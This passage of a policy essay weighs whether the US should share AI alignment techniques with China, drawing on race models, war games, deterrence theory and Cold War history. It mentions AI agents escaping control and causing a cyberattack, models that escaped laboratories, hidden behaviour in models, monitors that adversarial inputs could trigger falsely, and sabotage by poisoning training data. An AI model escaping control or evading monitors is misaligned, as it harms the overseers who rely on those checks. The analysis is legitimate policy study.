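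If an offer revealed that the United States was only slightly ahead, both countries would therefore have a reason to cut corners. But the offer might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to do that. Halving enmity would double the safety level of the leader that is 0.2 ahead and reduce its risk from 80 to 60 per cent. The offer's net effect would depend on how much it revealed and how much it reduced enmity.

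The model leaves out the alignment technique itself, since nothing in it can make development safer at a given speed. It also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous it is to cut corners, so a warning can't help. And it assumes that the highest score always wins, which ignores the role of luck in research.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a very similar race between two states. A number called decisiveness measures how much a small lead in performance matters. A state that leads by 0.2 has about a 60 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, and about a 98 per cent chance when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by sacrificing a little safety.

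Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main numerical example, when decisiveness is above 6, the race is more dangerous if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Below 6, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and one that learns it is close gains less by cutting corners.

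The paper illustrates these effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by saying that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. In 1957, however, better information sped up the American effort. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed Washington that the Soviets were further along than it had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to fall behind.

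An American offer could slow China down or speed it up. A sophisticated tool might convince Beijing that it is too far behind for haste to help, or that it is close enough to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the route to success becomes clearer. They point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb quickly. If Chinese researchers learned from an offer which approach to advanced AI works, the race could therefore become more dangerous as well as closer.

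This model does not let states choose what to disclose, as real governments do when they make an offer. It also assumes that states know exactly how well safety research works, though real governments may be wrong about how well the technique they offer works.

Openness has another benefit when both sides are trying to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because a firm can build a lead before the other responds. An exchange that lets each government see what the other's laboratories are doing might speed up a race if the states have no agreement, but help them keep an agreement if they have one.

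### War games and an experiment

People who play rival governments tend to race. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams representing countries and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played it at a session in Paris. *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, an article in TIME, reports that the American team had blocked all chip exports to China within about an hour.

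Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that companies in it generally raced each other, and often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. If real companies did the same, a government could accept a rival's alignment technique and announce that its companies were using it, while the companies switched it off whenever it slowed them down.

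In the RAND exercise reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior American security officials in a scenario that was run four times. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, so they wanted a way to find out quickly which it was.

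A shared method for recognising uncontrolled AI agents could meet that need and would give neither side much reason to develop AI faster. But everyone in the exercise played an American official, so the exercise cannot show how Chinese officials would respond to an American warning or tool.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested more directly whether people take more risks when risk-taking becomes safer. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The more often players chose the unsafe option, the more likely they were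 to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. This is some evidence against risk compensation, at least for a moderate reduction in a large risk. It is also some reason to doubt that warnings work, because players facing the greater danger were no more careful. Neither conclusion transfers easily to AI, since a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who took the risk, and players knew the maximum risk from the start.

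The other player's behaviour made more difference. If a player had just chosen the safe option and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent. Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so they are weaker evidence than a test of a prediction.

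If officials behave similarly, Beijing will respond more to how fast the United States is moving and how far China lags behind than to American briefings about the danger. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent suggested might make Chinese developers more careful, but if tighter American chip controls left them further behind, they would have a reason to be less careful.

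## Effects on deterrence and on preventive attack

If an offer convinces Beijing that American AI is unreliable, Beijing may also doubt the American forces that use AI. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145* that Henry Kissinger defined deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the opponent's belief in both. An offer of alignment techniques could reduce Chinese belief in American forces without changing what those forces can do.

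### Doubts about forces that depend on AI

Suppose China is considering a limited attack, such as seizing a disputed reef. It would gain 20 if the United States did not respond effectively and lose 80 if it did, so China is deterred as long as it puts the chance of an effective response above 0.2. If China thinks that AI-dependent American forces would work with probability 0.9, and that the president would use them with probability 0.5, it puts the chance of an effective response at 0.45. It would then expect to lose 25 on average by attacking.

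Now suppose Washington offers help with deceptive models. Beijing concludes that the forces would work with probability only 0.6, and that a president who had heard the same warnings would use them with probability 0.3. The chance of an effective response falls to 0.18, and China gains 2 on average by attacking. Neither doubt alone would make the attack worthwhile, since the chance of an effective response would still be 0.30 or 0.27.

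American officials could answer that the models that escaped in 2026 were laboratory systems, and that a drone's guidance software may have nothing in common with them. That answer is less convincing for general-purpose models, because the same companies supply the military. Patell and Guest mention defence contracts for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Analysts who reason this way may well also blame the American state for a company's failures.

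Nuclear deterrence provides a stronger answer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. A country whose AI failed completely would still have its missiles. In the example, if nuclear war would be a loss of 10,000 for China, a one-in-5,000 chance that the fighting led to it would cancel the gain of 2. But Beijing may not believe that Washington would risk nuclear war over a reef or a cyberattack, so an offer is most likely to weaken deterrence in small disputes.

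An unreliable system can also be frightening. Suppose Beijing thinks a malfunctioning American system has a 0.05 probability of striking back by itself if the president's response fails or never comes. The chance of a damaging response then rises from 0.18 to about 0.22, and China is deterred again. The danger deters China only if China can avoid it by holding back. If the system might attack at any time, restraint does not protect China, and Beijing has a reason to disable the system first.

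### Always and never

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never explode otherwise. Jason Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that these two aims conflict because any device that prevents an accidental explosion may also fail and prevent an intended one. The US Army objected for this reason in the late 1950s when engineers wanted to fit missile warheads with switches that would sense whether the weapon was in flight.

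Suppose a warhead without safety devices works with probability 0.95. Each safety device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash, and a 3 per cent chance of blocking an authorised one. Two independent devices would reduce the risk in a crash to one in a million, the American standard since 1968, but would also reduce the warhead's reliability to about 0.89. The required reliability is often 0.9 or more, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

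A safety device made the W47, the warhead on the first Polaris submarine missiles, much less reliable. The United States suspended nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, so the designers could not run the tests they needed to make the warhead inherently safe. Instead, they put a wire inside its core to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and a small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead armed.

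According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), corrosion kept the mechanism from fully arming in many of the W47 warheads that inspectors sampled. A large fraction of all W47s would therefore have been duds (later estimates range from half to three-quarters), and the number was growing as the warheads aged. The designers eventually replaced the warhead's first stage with one that was safe without the mechanism, and tested the new design.

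The public argument about this fault took place in the 1980s, after the W47 had left service in 1974. According to *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*, opponents of a nuclear test ban often cited an unclassified 1983 study by Jack Rosengren as evidence that weapons would become unreliable without testing. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* replied that the W47 had not been tested adequately before it entered service. Miller and his co-authors, who worked at the laboratory that designed the warhead, wanted testing to continue. They wrote that many facts in their report had never appeared in an unclassified publication.

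They were still selective. They described the W47 in detail, but referred to a weapon with a more recent safety problem, also fixed by then, only as "WXX" because its name was classified. The United States could treat AI faults the same way, repairing its own systems before telling China. Until then, China would have to manage without the technique. Engineers also can't be sure that they have repaired an AI system for good, because the fault may return in the next model.

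Disclosing a fault too early can reveal that some of a government's weapons are out of use. During the same pause in testing, scientists realised that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion in the B28 bomb, and the US Air Force suspended some missions in Europe at a time of high international tension. If Washington had offered Moscow a remedy that week, the Soviets could have guessed that some American bombers were out of action. China might similarly take an urgent offer of an AI control method as a hint that American commanders had switched off a system.

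A method that already works could have the opposite effect, because a rival has more reason to fear an AI system that commanders trust enough to use. If the receiver adopts the method, the state that offered it has the same reason to fear the receiver's system. Weaver reports that studies in the 1990s supported exchanges on nuclear safety among the five recognised nuclear powers, but warned that safer designs might make an adversary's weapons more reliable or quicker to use.

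### What to reveal and what to hide

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines when states reveal secret military capabilities in peacetime. A secret capability does not deter a rival that does not know about it, but a rival that learns of it may find a way to counter it. The paper argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

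A monitor that reliably catches misbehaving AI would be worth revealing to strengthen deterrence, because Beijing would have less reason to doubt the American forces that rely on it. Giving China a copy is riskier, because Chinese engineers could look for inputs that trigger false alarms and use them in a crisis to halt American systems.

Holmes, who reviewed Green and Long's article, suggests revealing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. A navy might show that its missiles can hit a ship at a certain distance without explaining how they find it. Doing the same with an alignment technique would protect American forces but give Chinese engineers nothing to use. The United States could instead share a monitor that its own forces had stopped using, which would help China without exposing the current one.

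Candour can also put the more honest side at a disadvantage. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships in the Cold War carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked invincible, while American ships, which kept theirs inside the hull, were better but looked weaker. A country that admits to faults in its AI could likewise seem weaker than a rival that hides worse ones.

The timing of an offer also affects what it signals. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists compensating for battlefield weakness as one reason states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis. If Washington first offered its techniques during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might suspect the same motive.

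### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Beijing might instead fear that American AI will work so well that it gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage. If Beijing expected this, it might consider a preventive attack, which is intended to stop a rival before it becomes stronger.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attacks to disable a rival's AI project are fairly easy, and that the threat of them can keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and becomes far more powerful than they are. Its rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished. If every state expects this, none will try to get so far ahead.

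Rivals would begin with espionage and could go on to covert sabotage, for example by getting an insider to tamper with training data. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with hackers or, as a last resort, missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It adds that the arrangement can be stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing.

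Under MAIM, the effect of an offer depends on which of Beijing's beliefs it changes. Suppose Beijing thinks that the United States will build superintelligence with probability 0.5. If it does, it will lose control of the system with probability 0.4. If it keeps control, it will use the system to dominate China with probability 0.7. Either disaster would cost China 100, so its expected loss is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) × 100 = 41. Suppose also that sabotage would certainly work, but would cost China 45 in retaliation and risk of war. China therefore holds back, but an offer could change that:

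| What Beijing concludes from the offer | China's expected loss | Does China attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 41 | No |
| Loss of control is likelier (0.7) | 45.5 | Yes |
| Loss of control is less likely (0.1) | 36.5 | No |
| Superintelligence is closer (0.8) | 65.6 | Yes |
| It is closer, and loss of control is less likely | 58.4 | Yes |
| Both of these, and the United States is less hostile (0.37) | 34.6 | No |

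Evidence that the Americans can control their AI reassures Beijing only slightly, because Washington could use a controllable system against China. If Beijing were certain that Washington would do so, China's expected loss would be 50 whether the chance of losing control was 0.1 or 0.7, and China would attack either way.

In this example, an offer that makes American success look closer prevents an attack only if it also convinces Beijing that the United States is less hostile. Offering a method for making a hospital's model safer would therefore be less likely to provoke an attack than offering tests for abilities that no public model has.

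Experts disagree about whether a rival is less dangerous when it knows more. In her chapter of the volume that includes Fearon's, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do and misjudge them. She thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable. But Patell and Guest argue that doubt can also restrain a rival. In the example, Beijing attacks if its estimate of American success rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it had wrongly started at 0.8, an offer that corrected the estimate to 0.5 would have prevented an attack.

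### Objections to the theory

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, doubts that China would want to attack at all, because its leaders might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy their work and put it to better use. That would give them more reason to spy on American laboratories than to damage them.

A continuing exchange of techniques would strengthen this preference, because China would lose the exchange by attacking. If the exchange were worth 5 to China, its losses from an attack would rise from 45 to 50. That would prevent the attack in the second row of the table, but not those in the fourth and fifth. The volume's editors list technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make peace more attractive than a preventive attack.

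Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI that a private laboratory had built. An official offer of alignment techniques might remove that doubt. If Washington can get a company to hand over its best safety methods for a diplomatic purpose, Beijing may infer that it could also get the company's models for a military one.

Fearon's argument weakens MAIM more directly. If nuclear weapons would still protect China from a United States with far better AI, China's loss from domination might be 20 instead of 100. Even if Beijing put the chance of American success at 0.8, its expected loss would be about 39, and it would not attack. Better control would also reassure Beijing much more, because most of the remaining danger would come from an AI system that nobody controlled. Reducing the chance of losing control from 0.4 to 0.1 would cut the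 expected loss from 39 to 18. Alignment techniques are therefore most effective at preventing an attack if Fearon is right. But, as Mueller emphasises, leaders act on what they believe about AI, and Beijing may not share Fearon's view.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM may not stay stable. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could stop a rival's project only by threatening to hit it with missiles. Some alignment techniques could add to that resistance. A method for finding hidden behaviour in a model might also find faults planted by a foreign saboteur, so if the United States shared it with China, Chinese projects could become harder to sabotage covertly. If one of those projects later alarmed Washington, it would have fewer options short of open attack.

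Methods for checking what a data centre is doing would fit MAIM better. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether a facility was building a dangerous new model. If both countries trusted such an inspector, neither would have to guess from intelligence reports whether an attack was necessary. However, the strategy also recommends that states get better at corrupting each other's models and training data. A government that followed this advice would find it very hard to persuade its rival to install any software it supplied.

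## Why rivals dismiss safety offers as manipulation

Chinese officials might take an American offer for a trick and refuse it without considering what it shows about American intentions or models. Sometimes that would be prudent, because a state can use an offer of help to slow a rival down, spy on it or write rules in its own favor. At other times the officials would be rejecting a useful tool mainly because Americans had made it.

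Washington could not tell from a refusal alone whether China had judged the risk accurately or overestimated it out of hostility. Suppose China would gain 10 from a clean monitoring tool and lose 40 from one with hidden access. Installing the tool benefits China on average only if the chance of hidden access is below 0.2. If the true chance is 0.3, refusing avoids an expected loss of 5. If the true chance is 0.1, but officials who dislike the United States put it at 0.3, China refuses and gives up an expected gain of 5.

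### Reasonable grounds for suspicion

A shared safety standard can slow the weaker competitor more than the stronger one, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a testing procedure occupies 2,000 advanced chips for a month before each release. An American developer with 200,000 chips would have to set aside 1 per cent of them, while a Chinese developer with 20,000 would have to set aside 10 per cent. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) quotes Liu Dian of Fudan University, who similarly argues that established companies can absorb audits and compliance rules but later entrants cannot. American export controls are one reason Chinese developers have so few chips, so an official in Beijing could easily suspect that Washington had designed the safety standard and the export controls to work together.

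The fear of spying is also understandable. In the summer of 2026, China's industry ministry warned of a serious backdoor risk in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), the ministry said the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to a remote server without their consent. A monitor for AI agents would need to see far more, because it has to read everything the agents do. Proposals to share nuclear locks raised similar fears of hidden backdoors. At least one former US official has openly said that safety talks are useful for learning about Chinese vulnerabilities.

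The suspicion Chinese leaders voice most often is that Washington is using AI safety to set the rules. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that in July Xi called for AI to stay under human control while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". She thinks officials who have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls on security grounds fear that AI safety will become another such tool. Bessent's remark in May about rolling out American values had given them some reason for that fear.

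Beijing has made this problem worse. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, China had not published a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. An agenda written mostly by American officials will look American whatever their motives.

### Reactive devaluation

Even a careful official may judge an offer unfairly because of reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. The Stanford psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues demonstrated it in the 1980s with a survey of pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area.

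The researchers described a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate the rest over about 15 years. Everyone heard the same terms, but the researchers varied whom they credited with the plan:

| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
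| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Some of this apparent prejudice could be sensible. Most pedestrians know little about nuclear strategy, and a Soviet leader would be unlikely to propose a plan that hurt the Soviet Union. If we treat the percentages as one person's degree of belief, a fall from 80 to 44 per cent would be correct for somebody who thought Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose a plan if it was bad for the United States as if it was not. That may be too cynical, but it isn't absurd. The survey therefore shows that the author's name greatly affected people's judgments, but not how much it should have.

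A second Stanford experiment removed some of this ambiguity. Students were campaigning for the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises. The university could sell a specific group of investments at once, or set a deadline for selling everything if apartheid continued. Among students who heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline, 85 per cent rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession, compared with 69 per cent of those who heard that neither was imminent and 40 per cent of those who heard that the immediate sale was about to be adopted.

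Here both plans came from the university, so distrust of the source can't explain why students thought less of whichever concession they were about to get. They may have wanted what they could not have. They may also have reasoned that anything the university was willing to give up could not be worth much. Officials in Beijing would be using the same reasoning if they concluded that a technique must be nearly obsolete because Washington was prepared to share it.

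In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who knew it came from their own side. The label changed their opinion even though they knew the conflict well and had much more at stake than Californian pedestrians.

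Participants in all of these studies judged political settlements, which nobody can try out beforehand. Chinese engineers, by contrast, could run an American monitor on their own models and count how many planted faults it caught, so their opinion of whether it works should depend less on who made it. Devaluation is likely to do the most damage when their superiors judge why the Americans offered it, because they have no similar test for motives.

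### How hawks and doves read the same signal

The costly signals discussed earlier were supposed to overcome distrust because a hostile state would not send them. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) tested whether people with different general outlooks interpret such signals the same way. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most willing to revise their opinion of Iran were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

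Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dove in Beijing thinks the United States is benign with probability 0.6, and a hawk puts it at 0.2. Both think a benign United States would offer alignment techniques with probability 0.8. If both also think a hostile one would do so with probability 0.2, an offer raises the dove's belief to 0.86 and the hawk's to 0.50, which narrows the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.36. But if the hawk instead thinks a hostile United States would make the offer with probability 0.7, his belief rises only to 0.22, and the gap grows to 0.64.

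The hawk may be reasoning fairly, since a hostile United States might well make such an offer out of fear of an accident. His reasoning is motivated only if he chose the figure of 0.7 because he disliked the conclusion that 0.2 would lead to. Outsiders can't see why he chose it, but they can check whether he treats both an offer and the absence of one as evidence of American hostility. That would be inconsistent, because if an offer makes him more confident of hostility, the absence of an offer has to make him less confident.

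The political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state in the 1950s, tended to attribute conciliatory Soviet behavior to Soviet weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles remarked that he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

Kertzer and his co-authors studied ordinary Americans, and officials may weigh evidence more carefully. If the finding also applies to officials, an American offer would make the people in Beijing who already want cooperation more confident in their view, but would do little to persuade the security officials whose consent they need.

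### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

Ronald Reagan's promise to share missile defences with the Soviet Union is probably the closest historical parallel to offering a rival safety technology. In March 1983, Reagan announced research into a shield against ballistic missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that a shielded United States could strike first and then shoot down the remaining Soviet missiles. Within a week, Reagan told reporters that a future president could offer the Soviets the same defence to prove that the missiles were no longer needed.

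Americans objected before the Soviets did. In a televised debate in October 1984, Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate, said he sharply disagreed with giving the country's most advanced technology to the Soviet Union. He noted that the United States had restricted high-technology sales to the Soviets for years.

Reagan made the offer to Gorbachev at Geneva in November 1985. According to the American record, he said the United States would share a missile defence if research showed one was possible, and he proposed that each side let the other's experts visit its laboratories. Gorbachev asked why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. He also questioned Reagan's sincerity about sharing, saying the United States did not share advanced technology even with its allies.

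Reagan set out terms for the offer in a letter of July 1986. He proposed that both sides limit themselves to researching, developing and testing missile defences through 1991. A side that wanted to deploy a defence after that would first have to present a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of negotiation produced no agreement, either side could deploy after giving six months' notice.

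A hostile president could easily have accepted those terms. They required the United States to propose a plan, which the Soviets might find unacceptable, and then left it free to build the shield alone. Reagan was promising that the United States would share something that did not yet exist, after he left office, and he attached no penalty for failing to do so.

The two leaders returned to the subject at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the meeting records, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the idea of sharing SDI seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil equipment, automatic machine tools or even dairy equipment, and that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits could not be shared.

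Gorbachev had real cases in mind. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries, which infuriated European allies. He lifted it that November, but the United States and its allies still restricted sales of advanced machine tools and computers through CoCom, a committee that coordinated Western export controls.

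Gorbachev's remark about dairies was a sound inference. Suppose he had started with even odds that the United States would really share SDI, and that a country willing to share it would have a 10% chance of refusing to sell ordinary machinery, while an unwilling one would have a 60% chance. The refusals alone should then have lowered his belief to about 14%. Reagan's assurances had to overcome that doubt, but any American president could have given them.

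The summit ended without an agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and at one point all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused. Gorbachev could not see why anyone would need a shield against missiles that no longer existed. Reagan compared the shield to gas masks kept after a ban on poison gas.

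Reagan probably meant his offer to share missile defence with the Soviets, since he kept repeating it despite his own officials' objections. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, warned him in June 1986 that sharing it would be an enormous transfer of technology, and that the Soviets could use what they learned to find ways round the defence. Gorbachev may therefore have misjudged Reagan but been right to doubt that the United States would keep the promise, because people who shared Adelman's view would have had to carry it out. This is the type-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

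Unlike SDI when Reagan offered to share it, an alignment technique may already exist. A government that hands over working software asks its rival to take far less on trust than Reagan did, but it still has to explain why it will share the software and not ordinary chips.

The Soviet Union met two earlier American offers with similar suspicion. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority over nuclear energy, with inspections and no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, since the plan would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had a monopoly on the bomb. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory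 from the air. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. The Soviet Union was the more secretive country and did have more to lose from mutual photography, and a year later American U-2 aircraft began photographing it without permission.

### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

The US has not formally offered China alignment techniques, but Beijing did respond to an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September. The essay was a company's appeal for slower AI development, not a US government offer of techniques. But Amodei publicly asked China to cooperate on safety, and the replies show how Chinese officials and commentators treat such a request when they dislike its conditions.

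The conditions were severe. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted the prediction most likely to offend, that these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

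The Chinese foreign ministry replied on 14 September. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He also said all parties should work together on AI.

The state-run Global Times had been harsher the day before, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance, The Straits Times reports in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also used a danger Amodei had described to argue for including China, saying that excluding it from global innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

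Stan also presents a commerce ministry statement about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to the essay, but the ministry issued it three days before the essay appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering American accusations of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In the same statement, the ministry said that China was willing to hold constructive and professional discussions with the United States about AI.

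One reason Chinese experts gave for distrusting Amodei was that he contradicted himself. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's help with pacing while openly trying to hold China back. According to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, thought Beijing would ask the obvious question of what cooperation on the most advanced AI would look like if China could not get the chips to build it.

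The other reason was money. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. The Global Times noted that the essay came out the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had made a similar point about Anthropic's June call for developers to slow down or pause, observing that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days earlier.

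The distrust extends to engineers who might one day have to install an American safety tool. On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely in China. In a passage translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu was also unenthusiastic about the AI race. He expected AI to match his own work within a year, and wrote that he kept going because other companies would build the same models anyway.

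Chinese readers had reason to be suspicious even without reactive devaluation, because they could take Amodei at his word. He said he wanted to widen the American lead, and Anthropic had been arguing since at least May, in a policy paper on its website, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

The science ministry's newspaper had responded much more calmly to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper had grounds to distrust OpenAI, which also wants the United States to stay ahead, but the report contained no request for Washington to act against China. This is far from a controlled experiment, since different journalists were writing for different readers, but it suggests that the demands attached to a message can matter more than the sender's nationality.

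Such demands can cancel the effect of a state's offer. In the earlier example, an informative offer of alignment techniques raised Beijing's belief in American goodwill from 0.3 to 0.63, above the 0.5 it needed in order to cooperate. Suppose new chip controls arrive in the same week, and that a benign United States would impose them with probability 0.5 and a hostile one with probability 0.9. Beijing's belief then falls to about 0.49, and it does not cooperate. The controls can spoil the offer without proving hostility, because they only need to be somewhat more likely from a hostile government.

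A benign government might still have good reason to combine the two. If it fears advanced AI in general, it may want everyone to build it more slowly but feel able to slow down itself only if its lead is safe. Some Americans thought Amodei's plan was too kind to China, and Leavy (2026) titled his piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by leading companies to get rules that protect them. Chinese commentators quoted him with approval.

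Diplomacy continued despite the angry words. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, ABC News reported. Five days later, Bessent and He Lifeng held the first session in New York. A government loses nothing when its newspapers publish an editorial, so American officials would be wrong to read one as a refusal.

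### The state broadcaster's two conditions

In August, the CCTV channel Yuyuan Tantian gave a clearer idea of what might satisfy Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the channel as one that often signals official policy thinking and reports two conditions for substantive talks.

Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to decide together how to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also wanted the United States to prove that any rules it proposed applied equally to American companies. In its view, Washington should investigate its own developers and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. According to the Center for American Progress, the post also called for publication of the rules that companies such as Anthropic use to identify their users.

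Each condition addresses a suspicion described above. A jointly agreed list of threats would make it harder to pass off an economic restriction as a safety measure. By asking for rules that bind American companies, Yuyuan Tantian was in effect asking for a costly signal, because such rules would burden the United States and a government that cared only about slowing China would be less willing to accept them.

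The Center for American Progress thought any serious discussion would have to start with the first condition, and that the second was closer to being met than it sounded. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. The federal government had used export controls to hold back Anthropic's models but had not restricted Chinese open models. But Washington's framework for reviewing new models was still secret, so Beijing could not check how strictly Washington applied it.

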